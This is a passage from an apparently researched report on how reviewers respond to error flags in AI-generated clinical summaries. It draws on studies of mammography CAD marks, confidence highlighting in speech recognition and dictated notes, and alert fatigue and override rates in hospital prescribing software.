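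One result from the later period suggests that CAD was harmful. Among 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD and sometimes didn't, the odds of detecting a cancer were 47% lower with CAD. If they detected 87% of cancers without it, they would detect about 78% with it. However, the confidence interval runs from a 3% reduction in the odds to a 71% reduction. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the few they read without it may have been unusual.

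The registries recorded whether radiologists used CAD but not where it placed marks, so their data can't show whether any cancers the radiologists missed were unmarked and overlooked or marked and dismissed.

### Why the early promise faded

Some early studies estimated CAD's potential benefit rather than its actual benefit. Povyakalo and colleagues describe one method, which was to check whether the software marked a cancer and how many radiologists, reading without the software, had judged that cancer worth acting on. This shows how many additional cancers the marks could reveal, but the estimate is right only if a radiologist acts on the one useful mark among about 200.

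The intended reading order may also have made the marks look safer than they were. According to ImageChecker's label, using the product as instructed did not increase the potential for missed cancers. In some clinical studies, radiologists recorded a decision without the marks, then looked at them and recorded a second decision. This design measures how many more cancers radiologists find after seeing the marks. But if radiologists search less carefully because they know that marks will follow, the first decision gets worse too, and comparing the two decisions can't reveal that decline. In a busy clinic, there may also be nothing to stop a radiologist from looking at the marks first.

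Clinics were paid to use CAD, so its widespread adoption was not evidence of benefit. In 2001, radiologists used it to read less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of the screening mammograms Medicare covered. CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

The later, disappointing results also have weaknesses, because nobody assigned CAD to clinics at random. In the 1998–2002 data, women at facilities that never adopted CAD were older and had denser breasts, and their radiologists were more experienced. Researchers adjusted for differences like these, but they couldn't adjust for what the registries didn't record, such as why a radiologist had read a particular mammogram without CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*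 (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers. It tested whether CAD could replace the second reader, so it didn't settle whether the marks improve or impair the performance of the reader who sees them.

### Suggested categories are not marks

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested a different kind of advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions were categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

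A suggested category gives the reader a conclusion, whereas a mark only shows where to look. Following a wrong category is therefore more like accepting a false sentence in a draft than overlooking an error in unflagged text. The experiment does not estimate d_u.

### Marks from current AI systems

Current AI systems usually attach a score to each mark. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had 10 readers from the British screening programme examine 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial system. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The drop was larger than in the 2004 study, and this time the same people read the cases both ways.

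But everyone read the cases without AI first, so anything else that changed between the two rounds could have contributed. On 14 healthy cases with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, though readers who simply followed the marks would have done worse. This suggests that something else did change. Readers may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also have led them to miss more cancers.

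Low scores could also explain this improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the 10 readers marked the case as suspicious without AI, but only two did so with AI. They may have taken a low score to mean that the software had analysed the spot and found little sign of cancer. Colouring every sentence of a summary could similarly reassure readers, even about sentences that are wrong.

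Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes rested on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. In comments quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. A 6% change seems small next to a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of the missed cancers and decided they were harmless, the kind of reassurance Alberdi and colleagues had suspected.

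A larger eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, found an overall benefit. Twelve radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, their AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%). Total reading time hardly changed.

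Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it is when the AI marks the cancer, but it also means that radiologists examine about 14% less of the breast when the AI misses one. In a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers says that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. The team is now testing whether radiologists should see the AI's output immediately or only on request.

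*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the best evidence on patients, which comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two readers, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. If AI support had made radiologists overlook many unmarked cancers, more interval cancers should have appeared. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest harm.

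MASAI tested a whole way of organising screening, so it doesn't show that radiologists searched unmarked areas as carefully as before. The additional cancers the AI found could have outweighed some neglect of those areas, as the break-even calculation predicts for a system with high flag sensitivity. It would be risky to expect the same from a summary checker that catches a quarter of the errors, as RadFlag did on radiology reports.

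Researchers have also begun to mark the AI's own uncertainty. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented at RSNA's conference, that tells radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, more than 99% of women have no cancer, so calling every mammogram normal would give a higher negative predictive value. The test cases must have included far more cancers than usual, and the figures don't measure how radiologists would respond to the warnings in practice.

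### How far the comparison with text holds

Errors in summaries are much more common than cancers on mammograms. A radiologist can read hundreds of mammograms without seeing a cancer, whereas the audit by Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31% of scribe notes. Flags on text can therefore be right far more often than CAD's marks were, so clinicians have a better reason to act on them. But one summary can contain several errors. When a radiologist recalls a woman because of a marked cancer, further tests may reveal a second one, whereas a physician who corrects the flagged kidney sentence in the invented discharge summary can sign it with the apixaban dose still wrong.

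False marks on mammograms and false flags on summaries also differ in the time they take and the harm they can do. Radiologists can often dismiss a false mark at a glance. In the study by Taib and colleagues, cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none, and some of that difference may reflect harder cases. A false flag on a summary takes perhaps half a minute to check against the record. Believing it can also do more lasting harm. A woman recalled by mistake faces anxiety and possibly a biopsy, but the tests will usually show that she is healthy. If a physician deletes a true codeine allergy because of a false flag, no routine test will reveal the error.

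The biggest difference is that radiologists using CAD were expected to look at the whole image anyway, and because a reading took about 30 seconds, skipping the unmarked parts would have saved little time. The laboratory losses on unmarked cancers therefore occurred under the more cautious policy, which is to review unmarked material too. Flags-only review would save time by letting clinicians skip unmarked text, although the instructions for CAD told radiologists not to skip unmarked areas. The temptation to skip is also much stronger with a long discharge summary than with a mammogram.

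The eye-tracking results are harder to apply to text. Even without AI, radiologists looked directly at only about a ninth of the breast, so a cancer can go unseen. A clinician can easily see a wrong dose in a six-sentence summary, but misses the error by not opening the record. Reassurance from a missing mark seems more likely to carry over to text. A doctor who vaguely remembers that the pharmacist changed the apixaban dose might accept the summary's dose because it isn't flagged.

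Hiding the flags until after a first read, as Tufano and colleagues suggest for code review, would enforce the reading order that CAD relied on radiologists to follow themselves. But it would protect the first read only if clinicians read as carefully as they would if no flags were coming. To prevent false reassurance, the hospital would also need a rule that a missing flag is never a reason to drop a doubt or undo a correction.

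## Confidence highlighting in speech recognition and clinical dictation

The clearest measurement of false reassurance in text comes from dictation software. Speech recognisers gave each word a confidence score long before language models wrote summaries, and developers soon tried showing the scores to users. In a 2006 patent application for AT&T, Amento, Isenhour and Stead described a transcript editor that marks words whose confidence scores fall within a chosen range.

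### How a recogniser scores a word

A recogniser considers many possible word sequences for the same stretch of sound. Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, used a method that groups competing words by when they occur in the recording. The probabilities in each group add up to 1, and the recogniser picks the most probable option from each. In their example, the result is "the cat sat":

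| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | the (0.8) | cat (0.6) | no word (0.6) | sat (1.0) |
| Alternatives | a (0.2) | fat (0.3), bat (0.1) | is (0.4) | – |

In the third position, the most probable result is that the speaker said nothing between "cat" and "sat", but "is" has a probability of 0.4. Software can therefore mark a gap where a word may be missing, which none of the summary highlights described so far can do. Vertanen and Kristensson showed such gaps as underlined spaces, which were wider when confidence was lower. They underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger colour for lower confidence. The line was too pale to notice when confidence was above 0.9, so 0.9 was in effect the threshold for highlighting a word.

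Most current recognisers are single neural networks, and a common confidence score for them is the softmax probability, which works like the token probabilities described earlier. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, warn that these models tend to be overconfident. They tested nine recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, and had no confidence scores for the 7,489 words the recognisers left out. Judging by the average error rate, these omissions were nearly a fifth of all errors.

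### Marked and unmarked errors in dictated text

Vertanen and Kristensson had 16 volunteers each dictate 40 newspaper paragraphs averaging 20 words. The software then hid the original and showed the transcript, with underlining for half of the paragraphs. Participants clicked on every error they saw and the software corrected it, so the times below cover finding errors but not retyping. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, was 8.5%.

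The software also scored the transcripts that it displayed without underlining. The researchers could therefore compare detection of the same kinds of error with and without marks:

| | No underlining | Underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with confidence of 0.9 or less (visibly marked) | 81% found | 92% found |
| Errors with confidence above 0.9 (not visibly marked) | 82% found | 71% found |
| All errors | 81% found | 84% found |
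| Time per paragraph | 9.0 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

Underlining helped people find marked errors but seems to have made them miss more unmarked ones. The gain was statistically significant, but the loss was not (p = 0.085). At this error rate, each condition had about 540 errors, roughly 200 of them unmarked, so the 11-point loss amounts to about 23 errors across 16 people. A few careless participants could account for much of it. Overall detection and time did not differ significantly either.

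Even so, this experiment comes closer to measuring neglect than the CARE experiment, which couldn't show how easy its unflagged errors were to find without flags. Here, people without underlining found 82% of the errors that the software would have left unmarked, so those errors weren't unusually hard to find. The detection rates imply a flag sensitivity of about 62%, since 92 × 0.62 + 71 × 0.38 ≈ 84. At that sensitivity, the break-even value of d_u is about 63%, so with d_u at 71%, underlining still slightly increases the share of errors found overall.

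The loss is more worrying because the paragraphs were so short. Skipping the unmarked words in a 20-word text saves almost no time, and participants with underlining weren't faster. Discharge summaries are longer, so readers have much more reason to skip the unmarked text.

If people kept these detection rates but the software marked only half of the errors, they would find 81.5% of all errors, about the same as without marks. Current recognisers can mark roughly half. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues, confidence scores marked 36% to 64% of errors, depending on the recogniser, and 41% to 55% of the marked words were wrong. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing it with the correct text.

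They then tested highlights on 36 native German speakers, who corrected three Whisper transcripts while listening to the three-minute recordings, which they couldn't replay. Participants reduced the word error rate by 47% without highlights, by 48% when the software highlighted about 4% of words, and by 45% when it highlighted 13% to 21%.

With the sparser highlights, the odds that participants changed an error were 2.6 times higher if it was marked. If half of the errors were marked, this would mean they corrected about 60% of the marked errors and 36% of the others. That fits the trade-off in the earlier experiment, but marked errors may also have been easier to notice. With the denser highlights, participants were not significantly more likely to change marked errors. Of the sixteen participants who commented on the highlighting, seven said they had ignored it after a while.

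### Correction speed, voicemail and audio

Experiments that measure only total correction time are less informative. In *Multimodal Error Correction for Speech User Interfaces* (Suhm, Myers and Waibel, 2001), 15 people tried several ways of correcting dictated text. With speech and pen input, they corrected 4.1 words per minute when the software highlighted likely errors and 4.8 when it didn't, but the difference was not significant. The confidence scores classified 89% of words correctly as right or wrong. Assuming that every word was right would have classified 75% correctly, because a quarter of the words were wrong. Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that people faced with so many errors ignore the highlighting and read everything.

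Research on voicemail provides little evidence for highlighting, though it is often cited in its favour. Kuhn and colleagues report that a 2006 study by Burke, Amento and Isenhour found a slight improvement in correction accuracy. However, Vertanen and Kristensson point out that the study never compared transcripts with and without shading on the doubtful words. The shading also had a different purpose, to help people skim a message by ignoring those words.

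*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for audio. Software read transcripts aloud and slowed down where the recogniser's confidence was low. Participants detected 12% more errors, in relative terms, and took 11% less time than when the software slowed the whole recording. Unlike readers, who can skip words that aren't highlighted, listeners still hear the words that the software doesn't emphasise.

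### Errors in dictated notes before and after review

Clinicians have long used speech recognition, and their signed notes show how well ordinary proofreading works. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of ambient scribes, states that human review reduces clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health systems dictated in 2016. The study compared each version of a note with a careful new transcript of the recording.

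The percentages count notes, not errors. A note is included if it has at least one error that could plausibly change its interpretation and so affect care, billing or a lawsuit. The review also had two stages, and a professional transcriptionist did the first:

| | Recogniser's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
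| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |

The transcriptionists' versions had 427 fewer clinically significant errors than the drafts, and the physicians' versions had another 20 fewer. An ambient scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% greatly overstates what a clinician's review alone is likely to achieve. The better comparison is the physicians' reduction from 41 errors to 21, which suggests a d_0 of about 49%, or somewhat more if physicians also added errors. Physicians might catch a larger share of the errors in a rough draft, where errors are more obvious, or a smaller share if there are too many to fix.

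Zhou and colleagues also cite a study of breast imaging reports that suggests transcriptionists are valuable. Major errors appeared in 23% of the reports made with speech recognition and 4% of those dictated conventionally.

Their notes also contain something very like a flag. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. These marks are easy to see and almost always indicate a real gap, yet 16 of the 217 signed notes still contained them. In three cases, the missing word was clinically significant. We can't calculate d_f without knowing how many blanks physicians did fill in, but busy physicians evidently don't always act on even very precise flags.

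Missing words were also harder to correct than other errors. They made up 35% of the errors in the recogniser's drafts and 41% of those in the signed notes. One physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The recogniser dropped "PRN", which left a normal-looking instruction to take the drug every four hours, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored the missing term.

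Recognisers have improved since then. According to O'Kane and colleagues, the best commercial product had a word error rate of 5.4% in a test of ten systems on narrated orthodontic records. An experimental system that added a language model reached 3.7%, compared with about 6% for professional human transcription. But dangerous errors can still occur when the average error rate is low. One system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes. Accuracy also falls when several people talk or the room is noisy, as in many consultations. The 2026 review still relies on the notes from 2016 for the effect of human review on speech-recognised notes.

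### Flags in clinical dictation and scribes

No published experiment appears to have measured whether confidence highlighting helps clinicians find errors in dictated notes or ambient-scribe drafts. O'Kane and colleagues' list of possible future developments includes speech recognition that flags uncertain clinical terms. In radiology, *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* states that detecting speech recognition errors "still solely depends on proofreading".

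Some radiology departments use flags, but these come from software that checks the finished text, not from the recogniser's confidence. *RadCLARE* describes a checker that shows a pop-up after a radiologist submits a report. Semantic errors fell from 4.19% of reports to 0.85% after its introduction. Most of this fall was in spelling mistakes, while left-right mix-ups went from 0.06% to 0.02%. The 1.4 million reports were too many to check by hand, so the software presumably counted the errors. If so, both rates leave out the errors it can't detect, which are the ones that matter for neglect of unflagged text.

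Such checkers can have low precision too. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test of a commercial tool for detecting left-right errors, in which 64% of the 898 reports it flagged were false alarms.

### How a misheard word becomes a fluent false statement

Many recognition errors are obvious from the text alone. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, "serial high resolution anoscopy" became "cereal high resolution anoscopy", and a patient driving a Camry was "driving an Academy". A hallucinated sentence is rarely this obvious, because a language model writes text that fits its context. When a scribe's language model rewrites a faulty transcript, it can also remove the odd wording that would have revealed a recognition error.

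The mishearing in this example comes from the same study, but the note and the probabilities are invented:

| Stage | Text | Available sign of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Physician speaks | "Rapamune 4 mg daily" | – |
| Recogniser scores the words | "Verapamil 4 mg daily" | Verapamil 0.48, Rapamune 0.41 |
| Language model receives the transcript | "Verapamil 4 mg daily" | None, because the software passes on only the text |
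| Language model writes the note | "Hypertension: continues verapamil 4 mg once daily." | None, because the model gives "verapamil" a probability of 0.98 |

Rapamune prevents rejection of a transplanted kidney, and verapamil treats high blood pressure. A physician reading the transcript might notice that 4 mg is far too little verapamil. The note gives a reason for the drug, which makes the error more convincing. A later doctor could conclude that the patient no longer takes anything to protect the transplant.

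The wrong drug name matches the model's source, like the stroke copied from old notes in the earlier example, so repeated sampling and a verifier would probably miss it too. A verifier might still flag the hypertension. Only the recogniser's score of 0.48 reflected the uncertainty about the name, and the software discarded that score before the model wrote the note.

Developers could keep the speech recognizer's confidence score for each word. Software that links each sentence of a note to the transcript could then flag a sentence if the recognizer gave a low score to any of the linked words. But a sentence often condenses several remarks, so the software would flag many sentences because of one harmless word, as happens with the minimum token probability. Checking only drug names, doses and negations would reduce the number of flags.

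Confidence highlighting would still miss words that the recogniser left out. O'Kane and colleagues report that recognisers often mistranscribe or drop sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's only answer to a question. If the recogniser drops an "uh-uh" after a question about allergies, the transcript has no doubtful word to flag, and the language model may fill in an answer.

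A flag on a misheard word also helps only if the clinician can find out what the speaker said. Products differ in how long they keep recordings, and half of the physicians' notes in the 2016 sample went unsigned for more than 23 hours. If the recording is gone by then, a physician who sees a flag on "verapamil" may have to rely on memory or the patient's medication list.

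## Alert overload in hospitals and how many flags a reviewer will heed

The physicians who signed dictated notes with blanks still in them ignored a mark that was almost always right. Hospitals know much more about how clinicians treat warnings that are usually wrong, because prescribing software logs its alerts and how clinicians respond.

A drug-safety alert appears while a clinician is ordering a drug and may warn that the drug interacts with another one, that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high. Other alerts remind clinicians about vaccines or overdue blood tests. The clinician can accept the alert, for example by cancelling the order, or *override* it and carry on. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) describes *alert fatigue* as the mental state of people who have spent so much time and energy on alerts that they ignore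 the important ones too.

### What an override rate measures

Clinicians override most alerts, and the range of reported override rates barely changed between two reviews published 14 years apart. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates of 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates of 46% to 96%.

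Many of these overrides were correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already tolerated the drug or the doctor planned to monitor its effects. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The alerts were of 20 kinds, chosen because physicians often overrode them. Still, a physician who overrode about 93% of such alerts could in principle have heeded every one that mattered.

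Other overrides were mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that clinicians accepted 40% of interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. About a third of 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most were inappropriate, and some put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that only 29% of 289 overrides of kidney function alerts were appropriate.

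### Too many alerts or too many false ones

Clinicians may ignore alerts because the number of them is exhausting, or because experience has taught them that most are useless. Removing almost any alerts should improve their response if the cause is fatigue, but if the cause is distrust, the hospital has to remove the false ones.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept alerts. But acceptance of reminders was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for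 the same patient in the same year.

The second result supports distrust, because repeated alerts give the clinician little new information. The first result could support either explanation, since clinicians who get more reminders per visit may also get more useless ones. Ancker and colleagues couldn't judge the relevance of the more than one million alerts, and they had no data on time pressure, so fatigue at the end of a long shift remains possible.

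In *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014), 461 hospital physicians overrode 93% of their drug alerts over four days, even though they saw an average of only 1.3 a day. Physicians who saw more alerts did not override a significantly higher share, so the number of alerts can't explain the high override rate.

Clinicians can also keep heeding an alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on a warning that appears only if a patient's genes make certain painkillers riskier. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with little change in between. Based on the published counts, they accepted about 96% when the patient had not taken such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. Clinicians seem to heed the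 warning much less when they have reason to think the patient tolerates the drug.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians respond to alerts less often with continued exposure. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In their own data, responses peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season may already have been vaccinated elsewhere. Distrust would also produce a decline over time, because clinicians need time to learn that an alert is usually wrong.

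On balance, the data suggest that clinicians ignore alerts more because they distrust them than because the sheer number tires them. This fits the chemical plant experiment, in which students ignored most alarms when nearly all of them were false. The number of warnings shown at once may have a separate effect. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that had appeared at the same time.

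### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

A Baltimore hospital tested the simplest remedy in 2014 by switching off all interaction alerts of intermediate severity and keeping the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
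| Orders with at least one alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Share of those orders that clinicians cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Orders cancelled after an alert | about 3,280 | about 2,910 |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |

*The fourth row is calculated from the first three. The last two rows cover orders with a single alert.*

The acceptance rate rose, but clinicians cancelled about 370 fewer orders. Removing alerts that people rarely accept raises the average acceptance rate even if nobody pays more attention to the rest. The researchers couldn't separate severe interaction alerts from intermediate ones in the earlier period, so they concede that acceptance of severe alerts may not have changed. They had hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to other alerts, but acceptance of allergy alerts fell.

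Cutting alerts can also remove the ones that matter. In 2007, the Dutch national drug database restricted its alerts about combinations of drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm. Van der Sijs applied the new rules to 49 hospital patients whose doctors had overridden the old alert and who had electrocardiograms from before and after. The new rules would have cut the alerts from 49 to 23, but precision would have stayed about the same (31% before, 30% after), and eight of the 15 patients at increased risk would have had no alert. Deleting half of the alerts at random would have done about as well. The rules were based only on the drugs, not on age, heart disease or kidney function, which also affect the risk.

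Better-chosen alerts have worked in intensive care. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which intensive care units switched, in random order, to alerts chosen for their setting. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the trial included 9,887 patients, and showing only highly relevant alerts reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations patients received by 12% to 14%. Doctors also properly monitored more of the remaining combinations. This is stronger evidence than a change in override rates because it measures what patients were given. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the benefit may come from introducing alerts rather than reducing them.

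### From a threshold to flags per shift

Suppose a doctor signs 20 summaries of 30 sentences each in a shift, or 600 sentences in all. A threshold that flags 5% of sentences would produce 30 flags, while thresholds that flag 15% and 25% would produce 90 and 150. If 30% of the flags were correct at every threshold, the number of false flags would be 21, 63 and 105, respectively.

In practice, precision would usually fall as more sentences are flagged. In the next table, 30 of the 600 sentences are wrong, and the numbers of errors flagged are invented. Checking a flag takes half a minute, as in the earlier examples.

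| Flag density | Flags per shift | Errors flagged, of 30 | False flags | Precision | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% | 15 minutes |
| 15% | 90 | 21 | 69 | 23% | 45 minutes |
| 25% | 150 | 25 | 125 | 17% | 75 minutes |

Going from 5% to 15% adds 60 flags and catches nine more errors, so the doctor checks about seven additional flags per additional error. Going from 15% to 25% also adds 60 flags but catches only four more errors, or one for every 15 flags. About 7% of these last 60 flags mark actual errors, even though the average precision is 17%. A developer who looks only at the average could easily set the threshold too loosely.

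The benefit of the looser threshold also depends on how many flags the doctor is willing to check. A doctor who checks every flag at 15% density will reach 21 errors. At 25%, they have to check at least 84% of the flags to reach the same number, assuming they skip true and false flags equally often. Raising the density from 15% to 25% adds three flags per summary. In data analysed by Ancker and colleagues, one additional reminder per visit was associated with 30% lower acceptance, and a drop that large would more than cancel the gain. Those figures compare different clinicians, so they don't prove that adding flags would have the same effect on one person.

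### Choosing which flags to show

Software could make flags more prominent where an error would do the most harm. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes hospital software with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. The lower levels also covered less serious problems, so the display doesn't explain the whole difference. When van der Sijs and co-workers added the level of seriousness to the text of alerts, physicians were better informed but overrode more of them. Software that ranks flags by harm also has to use the patient's own data, or it may have the same flaw as the Dutch heart-rhythm rules.

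Showing at most three flags per summary would limit the shift to 60 flags and half an hour of checking. The chart review of simultaneous alerts gives some indirect support for this limit, but there seems to be no direct test. A maximum is safer than a quota, because a quota would put three false flags on every sound summary, and doctors would learn to distrust the flags. Even a maximum would hide errors in summaries of long, complicated stays. It would also invalidate a statistical guarantee unless the developer had included the limit when calibrating the threshold.

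Van der Sijs describes an alert about an antibiotic that patients should take at least two hours before iron tablets. Doctors had to scroll down to read this advice, and the window had no button for changing the times. They prescribed the wrong interval for 98% of such drug pairs. After teaching, daily feedback and a printed table of intervals on the wards, the figure was still 79%, but nurses corrected many of the times. The share of pairs given too close together fell from 56% to 36%, and was 39% two years later. A second attempt on more wards, without handing out the table, had almost no effect. The attempts differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the needed fact should appear where someone can act on it. A flag on the apixaban sentence could show its reason, "pharmacist, 4 March: 2.5 mg", beside the text, so the doctor would have much less to look up.

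**Letting the reviewer set the threshold.** Van der Sijs asked 24 doctors and pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden alerts their hospital could safely switch off. No alert was chosen by everyone, and a quarter wanted to keep them all. Internists wanted to drop potassium alerts because they measure potassium routinely, while surgeons, who don't, wanted to keep them, which supports letting departments choose different settings. But residents, who had less experience, wanted to switch off more alerts than specialists did, often because they never acted on them. A hospital could let doctors reduce the flags on low-risk statements while keeping a minimum setting for drugs and allergies.

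Ancker and colleagues favour removing repeated alerts. In their data, after clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. Summary software could likewise store a doctor's confirmation of the codeine allergy and leave it unflagged next time. It would have to discard the confirmation whenever the record changed, because otherwise it could hide a new error.

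### Alerts interrupt and highlights don't

An alert usually blocks the screen until the doctor responds, but a doctor can ignore a highlight without clicking anything. Highlights should therefore be less irritating, but they may also be easier to neglect. The reminders that stopped only 1% of prescriptions are a discouraging precedent. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed a minimally interruptive system for 18 months. Doctors overrode 61.9% of its alerts, which is low for such systems, but the rate rose over time, especially among doctors who received more alerts.

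Hospitals also can't tell when a reviewer has ignored a highlight. Prescribing software records each override, so a hospital can at least see which alerts clinicians reject. But if a doctor signs a summary with a highlighted sentence unchanged, the log doesn't show whether they checked the sentence and found it correct or never looked at it. Asking reviewers to click on every flag would provide that information, but it would interrupt them as alerts do.

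Doctors may also be more willing to believe a flag than a drug alert, because a flag marks a sentence that software wrote, while a drug alert challenges an order that the doctor has just chosen to place, often for a good reason that the software can't take into account. Override rates of 90% for drug alerts could therefore overstate how often doctors would dismiss flags of similar precision. The rates also can't be used to estimate d_u, the detection of unflagged errors, because these studies counted responses to alerts and not the dangerous orders that went through without one.
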